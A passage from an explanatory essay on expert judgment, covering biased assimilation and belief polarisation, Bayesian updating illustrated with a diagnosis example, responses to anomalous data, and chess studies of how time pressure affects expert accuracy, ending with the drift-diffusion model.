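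Klein and Kahneman also disagree about checklists. Klein wants pilots to use them before take-off, but he thinks that in a complex and ambiguous situation it takes expertise to tell whether an item applies. Kahneman thinks that low-validity situations are "where you need checklists the most", because a list can limit overconfidence even if it cannot prevent error. He means questions about the process, such as whether several reports come from one source. Klein's objection largely doesn't apply to such a list, since people can use it without recognising the situation.

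Kahneman and Klein also disagree about when to use intuition. Kahneman would postpone it until the information is complete, since an early guess at a company's price will influence every later estimate. Klein replies that quick judgements help people see which information is relevant, and that methods for avoiding errors can also prevent insights. To settle this, researchers would have to count the insights people missed as well as the errors they avoided, which is difficult because missed insights leave little evidence.

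Klein, however, told the interviewers that "you should never trust your gut" if that means acting on a feeling without evaluating it first. Kahneman, not Klein, said that people under time pressure have to follow their intuition.

### Judging validity in advance

The two conditions are useful only if people can tell whether a field meets them. Kahneman and Klein admit that this is not always easy, and that the outcome of Tetlock's study was not obvious when he began. If experts perform badly, their field may contain no valid cues, they may have had poor feedback, or the researchers may have chosen the wrong experts. A formula that predicts well proves that a field has valid cues, but one that fails is much weaker evidence that it has none, because the formula's designers may have left out the best cues.

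Explaining experts' success by the high validity of their field is also circular if their success is the only evidence of that validity. An independent test needs a record of predictions and results. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler likewise include superior, reproducible performance in their definition of expertise, and they warn against using a type of reasoning as the standard instead.

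A hospital could run such a test on its nurses within months by asking them to write down which babies they think are infected and comparing their lists with the blood tests. The comparison should include the babies they think are well, to avoid the recruiter's mistake. Executives would find such a test much harder, because a company that makes one large acquisition every five years will have only eight results after forty years, and its market may have changed completely by then.

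## When it is reasonable to interpret data through a schema

Even an expert with an excellent record sometimes meets a finding that does not fit her schema, and she then has to doubt either the finding or the schema. In the best-known experiment on this choice, *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) recruited 24 Stanford undergraduates who strongly favoured the death penalty and 24 who strongly opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies, one concluding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. For each study, the students saw the result first, then the method, criticisms and the replies to them.

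The students rated the studies, and any change in their own beliefs, on scales from −8 to 8. Guess and Coppock (2020) reprint the averages.

| | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the study that found deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| Quality of the study that found none | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| Reported change in belief in deterrence after both studies | +1.4 | −1.8 |

Each group preferred the study that supported its view, a result psychologists call biased assimilation. Each group also said that the two studies together had made it more convinced. This is belief polarisation, in which people with opposed beliefs see the same evidence and both become more confident.

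The first result is much more robust than the second. Guess and Coppock repeated the experiment online with 118 people and found the same pattern for both results. But the polarisation appears when people estimate how much their own attitudes have changed, and Guess and Coppock know of no replication that found it by comparing attitudes measured before and after. When Guess and Coppock randomly varied how much evidence people read for and against the death penalty, supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, a 1996 study, reports that actual polarisation occurs but is infrequent. Taber and Lodge, in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, found it for gun control and affirmative action, mainly among people with the strongest views.

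Lord and colleagues did not blame the students for rating the studies differently. They thought it reasonable to trust a study more if its result agrees with what one already has good reason to believe, and to be sceptical of reports of virgin births or herbal cures for cancer. They criticised the students for then using the evidence they had judged in this way "to bolster the very theory or belief that initially 'justified' the processing bias". In their book *Human Inference* (1980), Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross similarly accepted that people need theories to make sense of ambiguous data, but thought people hold on to them longer than the evidence warrants.

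Scientists protect their theories too. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn argued that most research is "normal science", in which scientists take a theory for granted and treat a result that doesn't fit as a puzzle to solve within it. For about sixty years, calculations from Newton's theory gave only half the observed movement of the moon's perigee, the point of its orbit nearest the earth. Few people seriously considered changing the law of gravity, and in 1750 Alexis Clairaut showed that the mistake was in the mathematics. Astronomers were just as patient with a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, but in 1915 Einstein showed that this time the law itself was wrong.

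### How far one misfit should lower confidence

Bayes' theorem tells a person how much to change her mind. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a schema is right divided by the probability that it is wrong:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the schema is right than if it is wrong.

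Suppose the doctor with the thin, trembling patient is 99 per cent sure of hyperthyroidism, so her odds are 99 to 1. She expects a fast pulse, but a nurse reports one below 70. If 2 per cent of patients with hyperthyroidism who look like this have such a slow pulse, compared with 50 per cent of people who look like this for other reasons, the likelihood ratio is 0.02/0.5 = 0.04. The odds fall to 99 × 0.04, or about 4 to 1, so the diagnosis is still about 80 per cent likely to be right.

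Counting patients gives the same answer. Of 10,000 people who look like this, 9,900 have the thyroid disease, and 198 of those have a slow pulse. Of the other 100, 50 have a slow pulse. So 198 of the 248 people with a slow pulse have the thyroid disease.

The doctor can reasonably keep her diagnosis for now, but the probability that she is right has fallen from 99 to 80 per cent. A second, independent finding that fits equally badly would lower it to 14 per cent. A doctor who dismisses each misfit because she is "99 per cent sure" never becomes less confident, because she starts again from 99 per cent with each new finding.

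A pulse of 70 or more would have raised her confidence only from 99.0 to 99.5 per cent, because she expected it. As with any evidence, the likely small rise and the possible large fall cancel exactly when she weights each by its probability. A fast pulse can therefore support the diagnosis only if a slow one would have counted against it.

### When a test is worth its cost

The doctor could also check her diagnosis with a blood test. Suppose that the test is never wrong, that it would reveal a mistake in time to prevent all the harm, and that the harm would otherwise be 100, in whatever units she likes. The test is then worth the chance of error multiplied by the loss avoided. Before the pulse reading that is 0.01 × 100 = 1, and afterwards it is 0.20 × 100 = 20. If the test costs 5 in money, delay and discomfort, she should skip it before the reading and order it afterwards, although she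 thinks the diagnosis is probably right both times. (Real thyroid tests are cheap enough that she would probably order one anyway.)

An imperfect test is worth less, especially to someone with little reason for doubt. Suppose the test catches 90 per cent of wrong diagnoses but casts doubt on 5 per cent of correct ones, and each false alarm reduces the test's value by 10. After the pulse reading, the test is worth (0.2 × 0.9 × 100) − (0.8 × 0.05 × 10) = 17.6. Before the reading, it is worth 0.9 − 0.495, or about 0.4, because false alarms cancel more than half the benefit.

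The philosopher Thomas Kelly (2008), in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, separates how much effort to spend on checking a belief from how confident to be in it. The amount of effort is a practical question that may depend on whether one has a plane to catch, while confidence should depend on the evidence. A doctor who is too busy to order a test may be right to go without it, but if her evidence makes the diagnosis 80 per cent likely, she should still be only 80 per cent confident in it.

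### Doubting a study without discarding it

The same arithmetic can distinguish what Lord and colleagues accepted from what they condemned. Suppose a reader is 90 per cent sure that the death penalty deters murder. She knows that 70 per cent of studies are sound and always reach the right answer, while the other 30 per cent are flawed and reach it half the time. A study will then have a 15 per cent chance of finding no deterrence if the death penalty does deter murder, and an 85 per cent chance if it doesn't.

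She should think a study that found no deterrence is 68 per cent likely to be flawed, compared with 19 per cent for one that found deterrence. She is right to judge them so differently even if their methods look equally good. But the study that found no deterrence should still lower her confidence in deterrence from 90 to 61 per cent, and reading one study of each kind should leave it at 90 per cent.

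She would be wrong to discard the contrary study as flawed and count the other one in full. That would raise her odds from 9 to 1 to 51 to 1, or 98 per cent. An opponent who started at 10 per cent and discarded the study that contradicted his own view would fall to 2 per cent. Each would have discarded a study that had about a one in three chance of being sound.

The supporters in the experiment may have gone further than this. After reading the full account of the study that found no deterrence, they reported believing in deterrence 0.7 points more than before. The account included criticisms of the study, which could justify a reader in dismissing it and returning to her earlier belief, but not in strengthening that belief. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, point out that Lord and colleagues did not report how much the answers varied, so it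 is hard to tell whether this small rise was more than chance.

As Kelly reads them, Lord and colleagues allowed a person to give less weight to evidence against a justified belief. He objects even to this, because two people who received the same evidence in a different order could end up with different beliefs, each discounting whatever contradicted what she had heard first. This is a good objection to anyone who shrinks the likelihood ratio of contrary evidence to suit her current belief. It doesn't apply to the reader who ended at 90 per cent, because although she thought the contrary study was probably flawed, she gave it the same likelihood ratio whether it came first or second.

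### Counting a belief twice

Suppose a doctor thinks thyroid disease is three times as likely as amphetamine use. She notes five findings, such as tremor and sweating, that the two conditions produce equally often. Each has a likelihood ratio of 1, so her odds should stay at 3 to 1. But because she already favours thyroid disease, she counts each finding as two to one evidence for it. Her odds rise to 3 × 2⁵ = 96 to 1, and her confidence from 75 to 99 per cent, although she used the diagnosis to interpret the evidence for it. A colleague who initially favoured amphetamine use by 3 to 1 could become just as sure of that diagnosis from the same findings.

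*First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) models a related error mathematically. A person receives a series of signals about which of two hypotheses is true. She sometimes misreads a signal against the hypothesis she currently favours as a signal for it, but otherwise reasons correctly from what she thinks she has seen.

For example, suppose that six signals in ten point to the truth, and that a person misreads a quarter of the signals that contradict the hypothesis she favours. If she favours the wrong hypothesis, 40 of every 100 signals support it and she misreads another 15 as supporting it. She therefore counts 55 signals for it and 45 against, so further evidence tends to make her more confident in her mistake. Misreading just over one contrary signal in six would be enough to have this effect here. Rabin and Schrag show that such a person can become almost certain of a false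 hypothesis, however much evidence she receives.

They also show that her favoured hypothesis may be more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose she began with no preference and thinks she has seen five signals for a hypothesis, followed by four against it. She would conclude that the hypothesis is 60 per cent likely to be true. But she never misreads a supporting signal as a contrary one, so the four contrary signals are real, while she may have misread some of the supporting ones. Allowing for this, the probability is 44 per cent. A doctor who knows that she tends to see what she expects should therefore give extra weight to findings that seem to contradict her expectations.

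Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2017), in *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation*, call a similar process "double updating". Their decision makers use their existing beliefs to interpret each ambiguous signal, then update those beliefs as if the interpretation were the signal. Fryer and colleagues find this close to the best policy for people who have to interpret ambiguous signals and care much more about the near future than the distant one. Double updating therefore suits a doctor who must act today better than one who is writing notes for next year. If the notes record "thyroid tremor" instead of "tremor", the next doctor may count the earlier diagnosis as a finding.

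One remedy is to ask how one would have judged the same evidence if it had supported the opposite conclusion. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, had students do this while reading about the death penalty. This reduced their bias more than instructions to be fair and unbiased. The question helps because it makes a person judge the method separately from the result.

### When people may reasonably move apart

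Kelly thinks that some polarisation is reasonable. He first describes an unreasonable dogmatist, who argues that because his belief is true, any evidence against it must be misleading and can be ignored. The students in the experiments instead paid more attention to the evidence against their views and found flaws in it, many of them real.

Kelly illustrates the difference by imagining that Socrates presents an argument for immortal souls to Cebes, who does not believe in them. Cebes is a dogmatist if he rejects the argument only because he disbelieves its conclusion. But if his disbelief makes him examine the argument more closely, and he finds that a word changes its meaning halfway through, he has as good a reason to reject it as a believer who found the same flaw.

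People also look harder for other explanations of facts they don't like. Suppose that a state with the death penalty has a lower murder rate than its neighbour. Someone who believes in deterrence will probably accept it as the explanation and look no further. Someone who doubts it will look for another cause, and if she finds a plausible one, the murder rates should do less to convince her. Kelly argues that how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis depends on which alternatives a person knows about. These two people have the same data but know of different alternatives, so they can reasonably reach different conclusions.

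Kelly defends such uneven effort by pointing out that scientists also work hardest on the results their theory doesn't explain. *Virtuous and Vicious Selective Scrutiny* (2021) takes him to be defending it as practically rational. The effort still leaves a person with a one-sided collection of flaws and alternatives. Kelly compares her to someone whose only source of information about a man is an informant who passes on only the bad news. She may reasonably think badly of the man until she learns what the informant is doing, when she should reconsider. Likewise, Kelly says, anyone who knows about this tendency should be less confident in her long-held beliefs. This applies fairly strongly to an expert who has looked for flaws only in the findings that contradicted her.

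Jern and colleagues show that people's beliefs can also diverge without any difference in effort. In one example, Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that he is the stronger player, while Bob thinks Jones is playing white and concludes the opposite. If they agreed on how probable the position was under each hypothesis about who is stronger, their beliefs would have to shift in the same direction. They can diverge because what the position implies about the players' strength also depends on who has which colour.

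Their medical example involves four invented diseases. L1 and L2 are classed as allozedic, and Y1 and Y2 as hypozedic. A test gives the correct disease 70 per cent of the time and each of the other three 10 per cent of the time. One patient is tested twice, and one result is L1 and the other is Y1. The table gives the probabilities for a doctor who initially thought Y1 was the most likely.

| Disease | Class | Before the tests | After the tests |
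|---|---|---|---|
| Y1 | Hypozedic | 40% | 76% |
| Y2 | Hypozedic | 25% | 7% |
| L2 | Allozedic | 30% | 8% |
| L1 | Allozedic | 5% | 9% |

The first doctor's confidence that the disease is hypozedic rises from 65 to 82 per cent. A second doctor, who started with the opposite beliefs, becomes equally confident that it is allozedic. Neither doctor has counted anything twice. Both tests make L2 and Y2 unlikely, which leaves L1 and Y1. The first doctor already thought Y1 was eight times as likely as L1.

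Jern and colleagues then gave problems like this to 417 people online. After the two conflicting tests, people should have become more certain in the first version, less certain in the second, and neither in the third. When the researchers also asked which test was more likely to be accurate, 43 per cent became more certain in the first version, compared with 22 per cent in the third. Without that question, the most common response in the first version was to become less certain, mistakenly. People therefore responded to the structure of the problem, but many still got it wrong.

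The death-penalty students might have reasoned similarly. Suppose a supporter thinks that most experts disagree with her, and that studies give scattered results when the consensus is wrong. Two conflicting studies are then evidence that the experts are wrong. With the numbers Jern and colleagues chose, her confidence in her view rises from 80 to 88 per cent. Jern and colleagues don't claim that the students reasoned this way, only that the experiment cannot rule it out.

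Jern and colleagues argue that people cannot excuse every inference by inventing suitable background beliefs. For example, no such beliefs can excuse a gambler who grows surer that a roulette wheel favours red whether the ball lands on red, black or green. In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst argues that under standard Bayesian assumptions, polarisation that people can predict is irrational whatever their background beliefs. If a supporter knows in advance that reading the studies will make her more confident, she should be more confident before she reads them. Two doctors may therefore reasonably diverge over a test result that neither could foresee, but a doctor who can predict that every case conference will leave her surer of her diagnosis is making a mistake.

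*Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* argues that even ideally rational people can polarise while sharing a body of evidence that grows without limit. An expert therefore can't assume that a colleague who disagrees with her after seeing the same cases is reasoning badly.

### Ignoring, explaining away and revising

Someone who finds data that don't fit a schema can do more than keep the schema or drop it. Chinn and Brewer (1992), in *Psychological Responses to Anomalous Data*, list seven responses, with examples from the history of science.

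| Response | Accepts the data? | Changes the theory? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | No | No | After the rise of thermodynamics, scientists stopped mentioning that hot water can freeze faster than cold |
| Reject | No, and gives a reason | No | Millikan and Ehrenhaft each dismissed the other's data on the electron's charge |
| Exclude | Sometimes | No | Physicists left Brownian motion, the jitter of tiny particles in a fluid, for other fields to explain |
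| Hold in abeyance | Yes | Not yet | Ampère left one of his own experiments unexplained for over two years |
| Reinterpret | Yes | No | Critics of the theory that a meteor killed the dinosaurs said that the metal iridium had seeped down from the rock above |
| Adjust a detail | Yes | Slightly | An opponent of Galileo saw mountains on the moon but placed them inside a perfect crystal sphere |
| Change the theory | Yes | Yes | Chemists gave up phlogiston for oxygen |

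Ampère was right to wait, and Galileo's opponent was wrong to add his sphere, so the type of response doesn't determine whether it was reasonable. It matters more whether the person checks the explanation that saves her theory. Suppose the doctor explains the slow pulse by assuming that her patient takes a beta-blocker, a drug that slows the heart. This assumption is plausible, but it doesn't justify returning to 99 per cent confidence, because thyroid patients who take beta-blockers are already counted among the 2 per cent with slow pulses.

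But the doctor can ask whether the patient takes the drug. Suppose that people with and without thyroid disease are equally likely to take it, that it always slows the pulse this much, and that it explains the slow pulse in three-quarters of the thyroid patients who have one. If the patient takes the drug, the pulse no longer favours either diagnosis, and the doctor can go back to 99 per cent. If not, the odds of thyroid disease fall to about even, from 4 to 1 before she asked. A doctor who assumes without asking that the drug explains the pulse stays confident in her diagnosis, even though the answer might have lowered the odds.

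It is also reasonable to set aside an observation that doesn't fit the schema, if the person remembers it. Trickett, Trafton and Schunn cite Ryan Tweney's view that the physicist Michael Faraday did well by trying to confirm his ideas at first and to disconfirm them later. Waiting was useful because Faraday did eventually try to prove himself wrong.

Chinn and Brewer tested how the strength of a belief affects these choices. They gave 54 undergraduates a text on the meteor theory. Half read five pages of varied evidence, and half read only about the iridium. All of them then read two pieces of contrary evidence and a rival theory that volcanoes were the cause. The students who had read more evidence still rated the meteor theory higher, at 7.2 against 4.3 on a scale from 0 to 10. The others rated the volcano theory higher, at 6.1 against 4.5.

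This is consistent with Bayes' theorem, since the better-supported belief survived the same contrary data. But the students' reasons were less reassuring, because those with five pages of evidence rejected the contrary data 57 per cent of the time and those with very little evidence did so 54 per cent of the time. They changed their theory in 23 and 39 per cent of cases respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. So students who had just learned of a theory and knew one fact in its favour dismissed the evidence against it about as readily as those who knew its full support.

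Chinn and Brewer also included information in some of the texts that students could use to reject or reinterpret the contrary evidence, but hardly any students used it. The researchers suggested that the students had relied on their own knowledge instead, and acknowledged that this explanation was itself a reinterpretation of anomalous data.

### When to keep the schema

A schema should outweigh an observation that doesn't fit it only if the schema has a strong record of being right. The doctor should base her 99 per cent on how often such diagnoses have proved right, in a field where she could learn the outcome, and not on how sure she feels. If only 90 per cent of them have proved right, the same slow pulse lowers the probability of her diagnosis from 90 to 26 per cent, and she should start looking for another.

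Unreliable data are another good reason to keep the schema. Suppose the pulse monitor malfunctions one time in ten, and when it does, half its readings are slow whatever the patient has. After a slow reading, the doctor's confidence should then fall only to 93 per cent, instead of 80. But she has to know about the fault independently of this reading. She also has to trust the monitor less when it agrees with her, or she is making the same mistake as the death-penalty students.

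Relying on a schema is also more reasonable when checking it would cause a harmful delay. A fire grows while a commander waits for a better view of the burning building, so he may be right to act on a schema that he would question if he had an hour. A doctor who needs only to ask about a beta-blocker does not have that reason to skip the check.

Finally, an expert can act on a doubtful schema if mistakes do little harm and she can undo them. If a doctor starts a drug that she can stop next week, the loss from a wrong diagnosis might be 2 instead of 100. At 80 per cent confidence, a perfect test would reduce her expected loss by only 0.4, far less than the loss of 5 from running the test, so she can reasonably start the drug without it. She should not send the same patient to have her thyroid removed on that evidence, because the operation cannot be undone.

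## Does less time cost experts accuracy? Evidence from chess

An expert who acts on a schema without checking it saves time but may lose accuracy. Researchers can measure any loss in chess because clocks record how long players think, ratings identify the experts, and engines can grade each move. Engines are programs that search millions of positions, and the best ones now play far better than any human.

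In Simon's view, mastery is mainly recognition, so a master with a few seconds should play almost as well as one with several minutes, while a weaker player, who has to work more out, should get much worse. If skilled calculation is also part of mastery, time pressure should hurt masters too. Much of the dispute has been about how small the loss must be to count as "almost as well".

### Evidence that masters lose little

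In 1988, Calderwood, Klein and Crandall compared three masters with three Class B players, in blitz and in slower games with 90 minutes for 40 moves. Grandmasters graded the moves. The Class B players made worse moves in blitz, while the masters seemed unaffected by the time pressure. Vidulich and Tsang (2026), in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, object that six players is a very small sample. The grades also did not differ between the two groups in the slower games, although masters with those ratings should have won nearly every game against the Class B players. Graders who could not tell the masters' moves from the Class B players' moves could easily have missed a decline in the masters' play in blitz.

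In *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* (1996), Gobet and Simon studied matches in which Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played four to eight strong opponents at once. Dividing his time between the boards left him little time to look ahead. He performed like a player rated 2646, compared with 2750 in ordinary play. Gobet and Simon considered the drop slight and concluded that he relied mainly on recognition.

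The philosopher Barbara Montero replied that the drop was substantial. A player rated 104 points below his opponent can expect to score about 35 per cent, so Kasparov at his simultaneous-match strength would have lost clearly to Kasparov at his usual tournament strength. Gobet added four more matches in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess* and reported a median performance of 2682, which would raise the expected score to 40 per cent. The middle half of Kasparov's results still spanned about 200 points, so both estimates are rough. Even the lower estimate, 2646, is well above the usual grandmaster level of about 2500. With less time, Kasparov lost much of his lead over his closest rivals but little of his lead over an ordinary master.

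In *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* (2004), Burns studied blitz tournaments, in which each player had five minutes for the whole game, less than 5 per cent of the normal time. Yet the blitz results accounted for up to 81 per cent of the variation in players' ratings. Vidulich and Tsang reply that 19 to 36 per cent of the variation, depending on the tournament, remained unexplained.

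A more basic problem is that a correlation compares players with one another, so it cannot show whether they all play worse in blitz. If players rated 2000, 2200, 2400 and 2600 all played 300 points worse in blitz, their blitz results would still correlate perfectly with their ratings. Fast games also leave some time to calculate. Chang and Lane found in 2016 that blitz players, especially strong ones, spent considerable time on some moves, so part of the 81 per cent may reflect skill at calculating quickly.

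Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas tested the same idea in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill* (2007), using games from an online server and world championship matches. In both, skill differences predicted results less well when players had less time. They concluded that slow processes such as search are at least as important to strong players as to weak ones. Burns had also found that blitz narrows the gap between players, but less so at higher levels. Another explanation is that hurried players make more slips and sometimes run out of time, so chance would affect more results even if skill consisted entirely of recognition.

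### Grandmasters in faster games

Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst (2003) used a computer to identify blunders in grandmasters' games. They compared rapid games from six editions of a tournament in Monaco, with less than 30 seconds per move on average, with classical games between the same players, with about three minutes per move. They generally counted a move as a blunder if it was at least 1.5 pawns worse than the computer's best move. (A pawn is the usual unit of advantage in chess.) The grandmasters made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in classical games and 6.85 in rapid ones. For a player who makes 40 moves a game, that is one blunder every five classical games or every three or four rapid games. The average blunder was also about half a pawn larger in the rapid games.

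Gobet replied that recognition theories also predict some loss of accuracy, and that the observed loss was modest. The players had less than a sixth of the time and made 36.5 per cent more blunders. He argued that if their skill depended mainly on search, cutting search by a factor of six should have reduced their accuracy more.

That argument assumes that the value of search grows roughly in proportion to the number of positions a player examines. But the number of positions increases exponentially with depth. If a player considers three moves at each step, examining a sixth as many positions makes her search only about 1.6 single moves shallower. She could depend heavily on looking ahead and still play only slightly worse when she has less time.

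Gobet made a stronger point when he said that nobody could call the increase large or small without something to compare it with. Vidulich and Tsang's first study allows a rough comparison. They studied 20 grandmasters, including Kasparov, who had played both a standard and a blitz tournament at Wijk aan Zee in the Netherlands in 1998 or 1999. They matched each standard game with the blitz game between the same two players, which gave them 104 pairs of games.

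They measured how many pawns worse each move was than the engine's best move, counted zero when the engine found nothing better, and averaged over all the moves. This average, which they call the expected blunder per move, includes small errors as well as the large ones Chabris and Hearst counted.

| | Standard | Blitz |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per move | 3 minutes | 7.5 seconds |
| Moves with an error | 20% | 27% |
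| Average size of an error, in pawns | 0.98 | 1.45 |
| Expected blunder per move, in pawns | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Expected blunder per move, winners only | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Expected blunder per move, losers only | 0.39 | 0.57 |

The expected blunder per move nearly doubled in blitz, and 18 of the 20 grandmasters did worse. The increase was 0.18, three-quarters of the 0.24 difference between losers and winners in the standard games. By that comparison, the loss of accuracy was large enough to matter a great deal to a grandmaster. However, the players had only a twenty-fourth of the time, and the engine still could not improve on 73 per cent of their moves.

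The two tournaments produced different positions, so some of the blitz errors may have come from harder positions. A blunder early in a game can leave both players in a confused position where further blunders are more likely. The engine dated from 2005, and a modern one would probably find more errors in both tournaments.

Even a large loss of accuracy would not prove that the grandmasters lacked time for something other than recognition, because, as Gobet points out, recognition also operates during search. A master imagines a move, recognises a pattern in the resulting position, and thinks of a reply. With less time, she looks ahead less and recognises fewer patterns. Gobet built a computer model of this process. When it had enough patterns to approximate a grandmaster, 85 per cent of the moves it examined came from chunks and templates, and the rest came from general rules. The blitz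 results therefore count against the claim that masters can do without search, but they are compatible with the claim that masters need patterns to search well.

### First moves and final moves

Jerad Moxley and colleagues (2012) gave chess players tactical positions, with five minutes for each, and asked them to think aloud while they looked for the best move. The stronger group had an average rating of 2194 and the weaker group 1836. The researchers then compared the first move each player mentioned with the one he chose after deliberating, using software to grade both.

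The final moves were better than the first ones in both groups, especially in difficult positions. The table of how often players kept their first move shows that they often changed their minds.

| | Easy positions | Difficult positions |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger players | 73% | 22% |
| Weaker players | 50% | 25% |

The stronger players could usually rely on their first idea in easy positions, but in difficult ones they abandoned it as often as the weaker players did, and they benefited from doing so. This fits poorly with the idea that experts mostly carry out the first option they think of. It fits better with Klein's own chess experiment, in which more than a third of the first moves earned no points.

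Moxley and colleagues conclude that deliberation improves the choices of experts as well as beginners. Their stronger players were good but well below grandmaster level, and experiments with other players have given different results. Raab and colleagues report that time pressure did not lower the quality of the strongest group's moves in a study of 34 players by Medvegy and his co-authors. In their own study of 92 weaker players, intuitive choices were no worse than deliberate ones.

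The kind of position may explain part of the disagreement. Moxley's positions were all tactical, so players had to find a specific sequence of moves. Half of the positions in the other two experiments were strategic and called for a long-term plan. *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* reports that less skilled players had more trouble with tactics than with strategy, especially under time pressure, and Raab and colleagues found the same weakness. A player can check a tactical idea by working through the replies, so extra time helps. Judging which long-term plan is best may depend more on what she already knows. This explanation is tentative because each of those two experiments used only four positions. The absence of an effect among ten masters is also weak evidence against the larger loss that Vidulich and Tsang found in 20 grandmasters over whole games.

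### World champions and the clock

Vidulich and Tsang's second study looked at time pressure that players had brought on themselves. It covered 11 world championship matches between seven players who all held the title at some point, from Mikhail Botvinnik to Kasparov. Each player had 150 minutes for his first 40 moves and then received another hour.

The champions played their openings quickly, mostly from memory, then slowed to more than six minutes a move. They had to hurry as move 40 approached, and averaged less than two minutes a move in the last five moves before it. Their expected blunder per move rose steadily from move 21 to move 40. After move 40 they had more time, slowed down again and blundered much less.

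Vidulich and Tsang then separated fast moves, which took less than a minute, from slow ones. In most stages of the game the fast moves were better, so champions who had time to think longer but moved quickly were usually right to do so. Just before move 40, fast moves became worse than slow ones, and their expected blunder rose sharply. Fast moves were also worse when players had five minutes or less before the deadline than when they had more. The champions evidently recognised many positions that needed little thought, but near the deadline they also had to play quickly in positions that needed more.

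Champions blundered least often on fast moves, but when they did, they typically lost more than a pawn. Their blunders on slower moves were more frequent but smaller. Vidulich and Tsang suggest that the slow moves came from difficult positions and that the extra time prevented bigger mistakes. If so, an expert who judged her quick decisions only by how often they were wrong would underestimate the harm they did.

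A fast move can result from deliberation rather than intuition, because a player can think while his opponent's clock is running. He may spend several minutes working out a reply to a move he expects, then play it at once if his opponent makes that move. Vidulich and Tsang acknowledge this and propose matches against a computer that replies instantly, which would leave the player no time to think on his opponent's clock.

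Positions may also be harder just before move 40 than at other times. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) offers a way to separate the effect of the clock from that of the position. It describes a program trained to imitate online players' moves, including their mistakes, based on the board and the time left. When the players were desperately short of time, they blundered on 11.6 per cent of moves, and the program on 11.4 per cent. When the researchers gave the program the same positions with plenty of time on the clock, its blunder rate fell to 9.0 per cent.

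On this estimate, lack of time caused about a fifth of the blunders made in time trouble, and the rest would have happened anyway. The true share may be smaller, because players who often get into time trouble may also be weaker players in other ways. Still, the result suggests that time pressure causes some errors in equally hard positions.

### Longer thought and worse moves

*Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) found that players on an online chess server blundered less when they had more time left on the clock, but more on the moves they spent longer on.

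In *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*, Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2026) examined the second half of this pattern in professional tournaments. They collected more than 215,000 moves from about 3,600 games between players rated at least 2500. They left out each player's first 15 moves, which professionals often know by heart, and used the engine Stockfish to find the best move in each position.

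Their analysis compared moves by the same player in the same game, so differences in skill between players did not affect the result. It also controlled for who was winning, how many moves had been played and how much time was left. It controlled for the difficulty of the position with two measures, the number of positions the engine had to examine to search to a fixed depth and the gap in quality between the best and second-best moves.

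| | Classical | Rapid | Blitz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves analysed | 80,633 | 62,825 | 73,945 |
| Usual starting time per player | At least 2 hours | 15 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Change in the chance of the best move per extra minute of thought, in percentage points | −1.8 | −10.8 | −55.0 |

Blitz players start with only three minutes, so ten extra seconds is a more useful comparison than an extra minute. Those ten seconds went with a fall of about nine points. Sunde and colleagues also divided the moves in each format into tenths, from fastest to slowest, and found a steady decline that was similar in all three formats. A few obvious, instant moves are therefore unlikely to have produced the result.

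The pattern held in many other checks. It appeared in the middle game and the endgame, in good and bad positions, and when Sunde and colleagues measured how much worse a move was than the best one instead of whether it was the best. It did not vary with playing strength, although all these players were professionals.

The professionals chose how long to think, and they thought longest when they were unsure, so these results don't show that they would have played better by moving sooner. The dermatologist with 100 slides also took longest when she was unsure, which made her quick answers more accurate than her slow ones, even though a time limit lowered her score.

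The controls could not remove this selection entirely, because a position that is simple for an engine may be hard for a human. Sunde and colleagues therefore also used Maia, a program trained on human games that chooses moves without searching ahead. Professionals found the best move more often when Maia's choice was close to it, so Maia captures some of what humans find difficult. But the moves they spent longer on still tended to be worse. Sunde and colleagues conclude that the remaining cause is probably how difficult the position seems to that player at that moment, which neither program can measure.

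Thinking longer may sometimes lead to a worse move, for instance when a player abandons a good first idea. The professionals' data cannot rule this out because their thinking times were not randomly assigned. But the evidence from imposed time limits suggests that extra time helps on average. Sunde and colleagues also found that, among moves that took equally long, professionals played slightly better when they had more time left.

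### The drift-diffusion model

The drift-diffusion model, a simple mathematical model, shows how the slowest decisions can be the worst even when extra time helps with every decision. Psychologists and economists have mostly used it for simple choices, such as picking one of two snacks.

Suppose a player is choosing between two moves, one of which is better. As she thinks, she collects evidence, and a running total records which move the evidence favours. The total starts at zero and drifts towards the better move at an average rate *v*, with random fluctuations whose size depends on the noise *s*. If the total reaches +*a*, she plays the better move. If it reaches −*a*, she plays the worse one.

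The drift *v* is high when she can easily tell the two moves apart. The bound *a* is the amount of evidence she requires before she decides. Her accuracy and her average decision time are then:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−2*va*/*s*²))

average time = (*a*/*v*) × tanh(*va*/*s*²)

The table compares an easy position (*v* = 1) with a hard one (*v* = 0.2). In both, *s* is 1 and time is in arbitrary units.

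| | Easy position | Hard position |
|---|---|---|
| Hurried player (*a* = 1) | 88% correct in 0.76 | 60% correct in 0.99 |
| Unhurried player (*a* = 2) | 98% correct in 1.93 | 69% correct in 3.80 |

In the hard position the evidence barely favours either move, so the random movements largely determine the total. It takes longer to reach a bound and more often reaches the wrong one, which makes hard decisions slow and often wrong. A player who requires more evidence before deciding is more accurate in both positions, because the random movements have more time to cancel out.

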